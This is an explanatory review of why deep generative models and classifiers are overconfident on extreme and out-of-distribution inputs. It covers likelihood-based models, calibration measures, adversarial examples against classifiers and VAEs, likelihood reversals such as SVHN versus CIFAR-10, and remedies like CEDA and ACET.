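# Why deep generative models are overconfident on extreme and out-of-distribution inputs, and what has been tried to calibrate them

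## What overconfidence and calibration mean for a generative model

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the probability distribution of data such as photographs, sentences or weather maps, and can then produce new examples of the same kind. Many of these models can also score a given example by computing how likely it is under the learned distribution. A model is loosely called overconfident when such a score, or its predicted range of outcomes, implies more certainty than the data justify. Calibration is the agreement between a model's certainty and how often it is right, and also the process of improving that agreement.

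The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so a model has to be trained on a finite sample. The usual method, maximum likelihood, adjusts the network's parameters to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training examples. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that this amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the data distribution and the model's, which measures how poorly the model's distribution approximates that of the data. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero density to a region where data occur, but density placed in empty regions increases it only by leaving less for the regions with data, since the total probability must be one. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) fitted a single Gaussian to data from a mixture of several, and note that maximum likelihood puts a lot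 of probability where there are no data.

For continuous data, a likelihood is a probability density, which can exceed 1. A variable spread evenly over an interval of width 0.1, for example, has density 10 everywhere inside it. Only density summed over a region gives a probability. Pixel values in digital images are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a continuous model can place narrow spikes of density on those numbers. Theis and colleagues point out that its likelihood can then grow without limit, even on test images. The standard remedy is to add random noise between 0 and 1 to every pixel value. The average log-likelihood on the noisy images then cannot exceed that of a matching discrete model on the original images, so it can no longer grow without limit.

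### How four families of model score an input

A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs two networks. The encoder maps an input x to a distribution q(z|x) over latent variables z, unobserved quantities that usually follow a standard Gaussian, the prior p(z). The decoder maps z back to a distribution p(x|z) over data. The likelihood of x is the average of p(x|z) over every z the prior could produce, and for a neural decoder that integral is out of reach. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

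ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

where the average E runs over values of z drawn from q(z|x). The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder recovers x from its latent code. For a Gaussian decoder with fixed variance it is, up to a constant, minus the squared reconstruction error divided by twice that variance. The KL term pulls each code towards the prior. Without it, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, the model could give every input its own distant, narrow spot in latent space, and the space would fall into fragments. The ELBO is thus a stand-in for the log-likelihood. According to *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019), it falls short by exactly the KL divergence between q(z|x) and the true posterior, the distribution of z once x is known. Training narrows that gap on the training data, and nothing guarantees a narrow gap elsewhere.

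A normalizing flow gives the exact figure. It consists of invertible steps that turn a Gaussian variable z into a data point x, so every x has exactly one z, and

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

The determinant measures how much the map from data to latent space stretches a small volume around x. In one dimension, if the map stretches distances tenfold, the density at x is ten times the density at z. A high score can therefore come from a z near the centre of the Gaussian, from strong local stretching, or both.

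Autoregressive models need no latent variables. They fix an order for the pixels or words and multiply conditional probabilities, p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁,x₂) · …, using a network to compute each factor from the elements before it. Each factor sums or integrates to one by construction, so the product is an exact likelihood. If the outputs are discrete, such as the 256 levels of a colour channel or a vocabulary of words, the product is a probability rather than a density and cannot exceed 1. The drawback, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes, is that sampling usually becomes sequential.

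A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed process that mixes a little Gaussian noise into an example at each of many steps until only noise remains. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* treats this as a VAE with many layers and a fixed encoder, and the training objective is again tied to a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Improved Techniques for Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Diffusion ODEs* (2023) instead rewrites the denoising as an ordinary differential equation, in effect a flow in continuous time, and computes the likelihood from that. Generative adversarial networks produce samples but provide no density for scoring inputs, which is why Lu (2026) classes them as implicit models.

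Researchers compare scores between images of different sizes using bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of values in the input. A lower score means the input is more likely under the model. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets this score as the number of bits per value that a compression scheme based on the model would need. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 256 levels of each value would score 8. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so even a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is a factor of about 2³⁰⁷ in likelihood.

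Yet a model can have a good log-likelihood even if most of its samples are bad. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws 1% of its samples from an excellent image model and 99% from white noise. The log-likelihood it gives any image is at most log 100, or about 4.61 nats (units of natural logarithm), below that of the excellent model. On CIFAR-10, this is a gap of at most about 0.002 bits per dimension.

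### Three failures under one name

The most familiar kind of overconfidence is a confident wrong prediction. For example, a classifier gives 99% to "cat" for a picture of a dog, or a language model puts nearly all its probability on the wrong next word. In both cases, we can compare the predicted probability with the correct answer.

An overly high likelihood for an unfamiliar input is harder to detect, because no later event shows it to be wrong. The error appears only when someone compares the scores of inputs whose origin is already known. People expect a model trained on one kind of image to assign lower density to other kinds, but several image models have assigned higher density to unfamiliar images than to their own training data.

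The remaining failure is predicting too small a spread far from the training mean, where examples are few. As a simple example, Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, trained neural networks to predict the mean and variance of points scattered around the curve x·sin(x), for x between 0 and 10, with noise that grew with x. The predicted mean was almost perfect within the range of the data but poor outside it. The predicted variance was significantly too small and did not grow outside that range.

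VAEs are particularly weak on this point because, when the reconstruction is nearly perfect, a smaller variance always raises the likelihood, so training pushes the variance towards zero. *Addressing Variance Shrinkage in Variational Autoencoders using Quantile Regression* (2020) gives this as the reason most implementations hold the variance constant. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, Miani (2026) describes a decoder that does predict the variance, mapping a two-dimensional latent space to images of handwritten digits. Its confidence was well calibrated on the training points, with high variance along the edges of the pen strokes. But its variance was lowest, and its confidence therefore greatest, in a corner of the latent space far from all the data.

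That example involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data themselves, and more data cannot reduce it. The exact edge of a pen stroke, for instance, varies no matter how many digits one collects. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, and more data can reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty should dominate in the empty corner of the latent space. But a network that predicts variance learns it from its errors on training examples, and there are no examples in that corner. As Miani observes, the variance there depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

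The kind of unusual input also matters. An extreme input comes from the same source as the training data but lies far from their mean, like the heaviest storm in a rainfall record. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, like a photograph of a street given to a model of handwritten digits. A low likelihood is correct for the storm, and we can check whether the model makes such storms as rare as they are or much rarer. The photograph has no true frequency to match and is usually expected only to score below the digits. The two kinds can overlap in practice. If the climate shifts, a record storm may be partly a rare draw from the old source and partly a draw from a new one.

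### What calibration measures can detect

Under the most common definition, a classifier is calibrated if a proportion c of all the predictions it makes with confidence c are correct (Pavlovic, 2025, *Understanding Model Calibration*). If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, its accuracy is 0.70, which is 0.20 below its confidence.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is a weighted average of such gaps across groups of predictions with similar confidence. Each group's gap is the absolute difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, and its weight is the group's share of all predictions. If the 100 predictions above are the whole test, the ECE is 0.20. If the model also makes 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that second group has no gap, and the ECE falls to 0.10.

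Researchers judge repairs such as temperature scaling largely by ECE, but it is a rough measure. *V-ECE* (2026) calls it biased and inconsistent, and says it tends to overestimate the true error. Its value also depends on how many groups the predictions are sorted into. A model can have a low ECE without being useful. In one of Pavlovic's examples, seven of ten pictures show cats, and a model that answers "cat" every time with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

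The same definition applies to predicted ranges, so a 90% interval should contain the true value 90% of the time. Weather forecasters, who run many forecasts together as an ensemble, use two other checks. The spread-skill ratio is the ensemble's spread divided by the error of its mean, and it should be close to 1. A rank histogram shows how often the observed value falls at each position among the sorted forecasts. It should be flat, and a U shape means that the observed value falls at or beyond the edge of the ensemble too often. A Gaussian forecast with half the spread it needs has a spread-skill ratio of 0.5, and its 90% intervals contain the true value only about 59% of the time.

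Several recent diffusion models have too little spread by these checks. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) reports that the spread of both its diffusion models systematically understated the true error. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) found ratios below 1 for most of the models it compared on two episodes of extreme rain, in June 2018 and June 2021. A diffusion model in its deterministic set-up had the lowest ratio overall. WRF, a conventional physics-based model, had ratios of 0.98 at a lead time of one week and 1.04 at three weeks for the 2018 event.

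Neural networks do not always produce too little spread. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) finds mostly too much spread in GenCast, Google DeepMind's diffusion-based weather model. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) reports U-shaped rank histograms, a sign of too little spread, for both a diffusion model and the established European system it was compared with. In that study the spread still rose and fell with the error, so it helped indicate which forecasts to trust even though it was too small.

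Ordinary calibration measures therefore detect the first failure well, provided the test data have labels and resemble the cases in which people will use the model. ECE cannot detect a spread that is too small, but interval checks can, if the test set contains enough extreme cases and someone checks them separately. For example, if a model makes 1,000 forecasts with 90% intervals and 900 of those intervals contain the true value, its calibration is perfect on average, even if the ten most extreme cases are all among the 100 misses.

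Neither kind of check applies to a likelihood that is too high for an unfamiliar input, because a density is not a prediction of how often something will happen. Researchers test for this failure by scoring familiar and OOD inputs and computing the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the score ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank familiar inputs as more unusual than OOD ones, as happens when a model gives unfamiliar images the higher likelihood. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can reach 1 even if all its stated probabilities are wrong. The result also holds only for the OOD inputs tested.

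There are six competing explanations for these failures: networks are unjustifiably certain when they extrapolate, Gaussian latent variables make extremes too rare, people mistake high density for high probability, the models learn local detail instead of content, training raises confidence above accuracy, and fitting a single model leaves out uncertainty about which model is right.

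## What adversarial and out-of-distribution experiments have shown

Each of these explanations has to fit the same experimental results, which go back to 2013. The earliest results came from image classifiers, and for a few years generative models looked like a possible remedy for the classifiers' failures. Researchers then found that generative models have failures of their own.

### Near-certain labels for altered and meaningless images

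A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. People usually treat the largest probability as the classifier's confidence.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a trained network give it a chosen wrong label, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried on every network, and the changes were hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. For AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the average change over 64 pictures was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

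Random changes did far less harm than adversarial ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.065 reduced one small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise about fifteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. When Szegedy and colleagues fed the adversarial digits to a second network with fewer units, it misclassified 20% of them, but it made no errors on digits with slightly stronger Gaussian noise. Harmful changes are therefore hard to find by chance, and some of them affect more than one network. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that most convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have this weakness.

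Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that people could not recognise as anything, unlike adversarial examples, which still look like ordinary pictures. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which randomly mutates a population of images and keeps the image with the highest confidence so far for each class. Within 50 generations, a network for MNIST digits assigned 99.99% confidence to images that looked nothing like digits.

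AlexNet was harder to fool than the digit network, and its confidence depended on how the images were produced. When each pixel mutated independently, the median confidence over the 1,000 classes was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. When a small network drew the images, a method that favours symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Nguyen and colleagues then retrained both classifiers with the fooling images as an extra class. AlexNet's median confidence on newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but fifteen rounds of retraining made no difference for the digit network.

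Those two studies searched for inputs that would cause failures, whereas *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) tested classifiers on unfamiliar data without such a search. A digit classifier averaged 91% confidence on random Gaussian noise and 92% on letters from printed typefaces. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 72% on pictures of scenes from another dataset.

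Familiar inputs tended to receive even higher confidence, so the ranking of the scores was more useful than their values. Ranking inputs by confidence gave an AUROC of 0.90 for separating digits from noise, 0.85 for digits from typeface letters and 0.95 for CIFAR-10 images from scenes. Ranking worked less well when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. A part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text averaged 93% confidence on words from weblogs, and its confidence separated the two sources with an AUROC of 0.61.

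More recent classifiers have the same problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, but on average more than 60% of the OOD images passed too. They also trained the language model BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and more than 90% of the sentence pairs from two other collections passed the threshold. These test sets differ from those of 2016, so we cannot tell from these figures whether classifiers have become better or worse.

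### Attacks on variational autoencoders

Nguyen and colleagues had suggested that a generative model might give a fooling image a low probability, which would let the user discount the label. Unlike a classifier, which learns only which label goes with an image, a generative model also learns how probable the image is. They could not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images like those in ImageNet. Before anyone had tested it thoroughly, two groups showed that small changes to an image could also mislead generative models.

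A VAE doesn't predict labels, so the attacks targeted its reconstruction. In *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) chose an original image and a quite different target image, then searched for a distortion of the original that would make the encoder produce nearly the same latent distribution as it did for the target. If the attack succeeds, the distorted image still looks like the original, but the decoder returns something like the target.

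The attack experiments used 25 pairs of images from MNIST and from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with 100 settings of the balance between a small distortion and a close match. Distortions of a size that can mislead a classifier left the reconstruction essentially unchanged. As the distortion grew, the output moved almost linearly towards the target until the two latent codes matched. At some hand-picked settings, the input still resembled the original while the output approached the target.

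For comparison, Tabacof and colleagues attacked classifiers on the same data. The wrong class's logit rose in proportion to the distortion, just as the reconstructions had changed, but the softmax made its probability jump suddenly. This explains part of the difference between classifiers and VAEs, since a VAE's reconstruction does not pass through a step that turns a modest change into near-certainty.

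Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial examples for generative models*, had more success. They attacked VAEs and VAE-GANs (VAEs trained with a second network that classifies images as real or reconstructed). Their most effective method on digits also steered the encoder towards the latent code of a target. When they applied it to 100 MNIST digits other than zero, the VAE-GAN reconstructed almost every one as a zero. About 85 of 100 house numbers were reconstructed as convincing zeros, and most reconstructions of face photographs resembled the target face. On MNIST, random noise of the same strength did not significantly change the reconstructions.

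However, the distortions were not always small. The average change on MNIST was 0.105, against about 0.06 for the small classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues, consistent with the finding that VAEs are harder to mislead. Of the first 12 altered house numbers, two looked like zeros to a person, and two more could be seen as either the original digit or a zero. In those cases the attack had partly changed the picture rather than misled the model.

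Kos and colleagues also describe a motive for such an attack. If two people use a shared VAE to compress pictures, the sender transmits only the latent code. An attacker who supplies the picture could make the sender see a kitten and the receiver see a request for money.

Neither group measured the likelihood of the altered images, so the attacks provide little direct evidence about density. Later work on why the attacks succeed is more relevant to confidence. According to *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019), a VAE can start to resemble a lookup table, in which the encoder gives each training image its own sharply peaked distribution and leaves gaps between them. A small change to the input can then move the code a long way, and a small change to the code can alter the reconstruction completely. Wider distributions would force neighbouring codes to represent similar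 images.

The theory in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) supports this. It derives a margin around an input within which a VAE resists attack, and shows that robustness comes mainly from a small encoder Jacobian, meaning the code changes slowly with the input, and a larger encoder variance. An encoder that is overconfident in its codes, with too small a variance, is therefore easier to attack. *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry* (2022) instead attributes the vulnerability mainly to the mismatch between the encoder's distributions and the prior, which distorts the latent space.

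These accounts suggested defences, such as giving the KL term more weight in training. *Diagnosing Vulnerability of Variational Auto-Encoders to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) notes that a VAE trained this way, called a β-VAE, tends to be more robust by at least one measure. But *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) found that the earlier defences did not carry over well from one dataset to another. It proposes correcting the latent code when the model is used, with a random walk that moves the code back to a more probable region.

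The weakness still matters, because image generators such as Stable Diffusion use a VAE to compress images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) retrained that VAE on 100,000 images, using distortions computed to mislead it that changed brightness by at most 8 levels out of 255. Some detectors of AI-generated images also rely on how well an autoencoder reconstructs a picture. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, found that imperceptible changes to a fake image increase its reconstruction error enough for such detectors to classify it as real.

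### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

The idea of screening a classifier's inputs with a generative model is older than deep learning. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the training inputs and declining to predict on any new input with a low density, because the classifier has probably seen too few examples in that region to be reliable there. Speakers at a machine learning workshop in 2017 were still recommending this approach.

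Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether the likelihoods from deep generative models can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow for images, on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a dataset not used in training. They also trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested on the MNIST digits. Finally, they computed likelihoods for images of a single colour and images of random noise.

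| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test set | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN house numbers | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | constant grey | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise | 15.77 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST test set | 2.96 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST digits | 1.83 |
| FashionMNIST | constant black | 0.339 |
| FashionMNIST | random noise | 8.69 |

The house numbers scored more than one bit per dimension better than the photographs. Over the 3,072 values in an image, that adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the geometric mean density of the house numbers was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of the photographs. Bishop's rule would have rejected the photographs first. The featureless grey image scored best of all. The rule fails on images simpler than the training data, but it would have worked on random noise, which scored far worse than the photographs.

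Overfitting does not explain the gap, since the CIFAR-10 training images scored 3.39, almost the same as the test images. A few unusual images don't explain it either, because the whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood. SVHN images had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

The effect ran in only one direction, so an explanation has to account for the direction as well as the effect itself. A Glow model trained on SVHN's house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than SVHN images, and one trained on MNIST's digits gave images of clothing a lower likelihood than digits. Glow models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and on ImageNet also gave SVHN a higher likelihood than their own data. The ImageNet model also gave CIFAR-10 a modestly higher likelihood than ImageNet.

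Nalisnick and colleagues also examined the two terms of a flow's log-likelihood separately. The density of the latent code was slightly lower for house numbers (SVHN) than for photographs, as it should be, but the determinant term, which measures local stretching, was much higher and outweighed it. Because this term seemed to be the cause, they built a version of Glow in which it is the same for every input, but SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap almost unchanged. They attribute the gap to the smaller variance of SVHN's pixel values.

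Nalisnick and colleagues repeated both comparisons with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model, and with a VAE, and each time the unfamiliar images again had the higher likelihood. The reversal therefore appears in three families of model that compute likelihood in quite different ways. PixelCNN, for example, has neither latent variables nor a determinant. Also in 2018, Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently found the same reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN in Glow.

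### Diffusion models and newer flows

The effect persists in models much stronger than those of 2018. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found that a diffusion model trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than clothing. They found similar reversals on colour images.

A flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned notably lower likelihoods to its own samples than to MNIST digits, even though these models never generate digits and their samples look like the training data. A model can therefore assign an image a very high density and still almost never produce anything like it.

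Li and colleagues used the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model built on the same type of network as language models, instead of the likelihood. The loss failed to separate familiar from OOD images. They also trained flows of several sizes on CelebA, and those that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images as OOD.

The most detailed recent figures are in *The Signal in the Noise* by Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026). They trained continuous flows by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, and used a network design taken from diffusion models. The table gives the AUROC when low likelihood is taken as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

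| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 |

An AUROC of 0.105 means that the house number had a higher likelihood than the photograph in about nine of ten random pairs. This is the same reversal as in 2018. Likelihood did better on some other pairs of datasets. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it separated CIFAR-10 photographs from faces no better than guessing, and a model trained on faces usually gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than faces. Bomatter and colleagues trained one model per dataset, so their narrow confidence intervals (0.100 to 0.110 for the first row) reflect the choice of test images but not variation between training runs.

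Differences in image size can distort such comparisons. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the faces to CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels, because enlarging the CIFAR-10 images would have blurred them, and a detector could have told the datasets apart by the blur. They cite an earlier diffusion-based detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones.

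They also tested the CIFAR-10 model on CIFAR-10 photographs damaged in 19 ways. These images show the same animals and vehicles as the originals, so any difference in likelihood comes from the damage. Likelihood detected four kinds of added noise perfectly or almost perfectly. The AUROC was only 0.19 for reduced contrast and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, which means that the damaged photographs usually had a higher likelihood than clean ones. The average AUROC over all 19 kinds of damage was 0.59. Removing detail from a familiar picture is often enough to make its likelihood too high.

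## The view that networks extrapolate with unfounded certainty

A neural network returns an output for every possible input, including inputs unlike any of its training examples. Training adjusts the network's parameters to fit the examples, which also largely fixes its outputs for nearby inputs. Farther away, the data do not constrain the outputs, and the network's architecture determines how the learned function continues. According to the first explanation of overconfidence, the outputs there are often far more certain than the data justify.

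Overconfident extrapolation is best understood in classifiers, where it has been proved to occur. A VAE's decoder has a related weakness when it predicts its own variance.

### Why a classifier's confidence tends to 1

Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such a classifier gives almost 100% confidence to one class when an input is far enough from the training data, in nearly any direction.

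The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies the ReLU. A unit with a positive input is on and passes that input through unchanged, which is the same as multiplying it by 1. A unit that is off multiplies its input by 0. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network therefore only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds constants, and all these steps reduce to one matrix V and one vector a. The score of class k for an input x is then

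f_k(x) = V_k · x + a_k

where V_k is row k of the matrix. Convolutions, skip connections and pooling do not change this conclusion.

Different inputs can switch on different units. All inputs that switch on the same units form a flat-sided region, and each region has its own V and a. A finite network has finitely many combinations of units, so it has finitely many regions.

Scaling an input x up to 2x, 3x and so on traces a straight line, or ray, away from the origin. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points of a region never leaves it, so a ray that has left a region cannot come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, every class score changes at a constant rate. The score with the highest rate eventually exceeds all the others by an ever larger margin, which the softmax function turns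 into a confidence that tends to 1.

The theorem requires only that no region's matrix V has two identical rows, because the gap between two classes with identical rows would never change. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it. The theorem holds only for "almost any" x because two different rows can still give the same rate in some directions, which together have zero volume.

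Suppose two classes have equal scores at the start of a ray, and the gap between their scores grows by 0.5 per unit of distance. At distance d, the confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−0.5d)), which is 73.1% at distance 2, 92.4% at distance 5, 99.3% at distance 10 and 99.995% at distance 20. These values are the same even if no training example lies beyond distance 2.

Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number chosen on held-out data, does not solve this problem. Dividing by 2 halves the gap's growth to 0.25 per unit of distance, so the confidence reaches 99.3% at distance 20 instead of 10. Hein and colleagues conclude that no processing of the softmax output can identify these inputs, and that only a different architecture would solve the problem completely.

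An input can also be extreme in just one feature, such as a blood value far outside the usual range. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the theorem to this case. As one feature grows while the others stay fixed, the prediction approaches a constant, and under a mild further condition, one class receives all the probability in the limit.

Not every classifier extrapolates this way. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes each class score as a weighted sum of Gaussian bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples every bump is close to zero, so all the scores are close to zero and the softmax gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. The confidence in every class is within ε of 1/K if the distance r to the nearest training example satisfies

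r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(A / log(1 + Kε))

Here γ sets how quickly the bumps fall off, and A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% once the nearest example is about 2.2 units away. An RBF network and a ReLU network could make the same predictions on all the training data but have very different confidence far from it.

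Two later methods are meant to give ReLU networks the same property. Dey, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, keep the regions of a trained network that contain training examples, but replace the linear function in each with a Gaussian fitted to those examples. They prove that the confidence in each class approaches that class's share of the training data as the input moves away from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) keeps the linear functions and adds an extra class, whose score grows faster than the others as the input moves away from the data. This provably lowers the confidence in the real classes.

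### Training on noise

Pixel values have an upper limit, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not strictly apply to images. To see how much scaling is needed in practice, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that brought the classifier to 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of MNIST digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 photographs and 28.1 for SVHN house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range, but after they forced the values back into it, these classifiers still gave at least 98.7% of the images a confidence above 95%.

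They also proposed two remedies that keep the architecture unchanged and make half of every training batch noise. The noise images are either random pixels or training images with their pixels shuffled, and all are blurred so that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. The simpler method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), adds a penalty for high confidence on these images. Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) first alters each noise image to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and then applies the penalty to the altered image.

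The table gives the mean confidence of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test set | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
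| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |

Both methods solved the problem for noise without increasing the classification error, but only ACET kept confidence low when inputs near the noise were chosen to raise it. Confidence also fell sharply on house numbers, which neither method had used in training, but it did not change for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those of CIFAR-10. ACET did not remove the behaviour that the theorem describes. Random noise still reached 99.9% confidence when scaled up, though the median scaling factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the factor was 9.9 with or without ACET.

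The benefit on house numbers held up poorly when Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) retested both methods in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*. On uniform noise, both again lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence to about 10%. On house numbers, its mean confidence was 84.2% with standard training, 71.6% with CEDA and 82.2% with ACET. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, both methods raised confidence on house numbers, from 48.3% to about 63%. Low confidence on noise does not guarantee low confidence on other unfamiliar images.

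Tang, Du and colleagues replace the noise with ambiguous images. To make them, they encode the training images, pick points between the codes of quite different images and decode those points. Training for low confidence on these ambiguous images reduced the mean confidence on house numbers to 13.2% and on CIFAR-100 to 64.8%, but raised the error on CIFAR-10 itself from 5.8% to 7.5%. Other groups train on real outlier images instead.

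### How often unfamiliar images cause this failure

A classifier's confidence carries some information even away from its training data, because it detects unfamiliar images better than guessing would. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports AUROC values from 0.75 to 0.99 for this task across datasets and architectures, where guessing would score 0.5. Methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05.

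Pearce and colleagues accept the theorem but argue that it describes an unusual kind of unfamiliar input, one made by multiplying a familiar input by a large number. This also multiplies the last layer's activations, which raises confidence. Scaling is the most obvious way to leave the training data in a two-dimensional diagram, but a picture of a shoe is not a picture of a digit with its pixel values multiplied. A digit classifier has learned to respond to the strokes that distinguish digits, and a shoe contains few of them or combines them oddly. The last layer's activations are therefore usually weaker, which lowers confidence just as a higher temperature does.

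To test this, they trained a network on digits reduced to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, then scored about 100 million random patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence in each class were noisy but had recognisable features of the digits.

A second experiment showed that the directions of the last layer's weights matter too. Trained networks tend to space the weight vectors of their classes evenly, which leaves a large region of low confidence between them. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of digit and tested it on clothing from FashionMNIST. Its AUROC was 0.986 with normal training and 0.989 when they fixed the weights in an evenly spaced arrangement. With three badly spaced arrangements it was between 0.695 and 0.736, although accuracy on the digits stayed above 99%.

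They also estimated how much of the remaining error comes from extrapolation. They trained networks on each of five image collections, used the other four as unfamiliar data, and got an average AUROC of 0.884. They then fitted a density to the last-layer activations and ranked images by that density, which raised the average to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 0.042 mainly to extrapolation, although some of it comes from ambiguous training images. They attribute the remaining 0.074 to overlap, where familiar and unfamiliar images produce the same activations and no score based on those activations can separate them.

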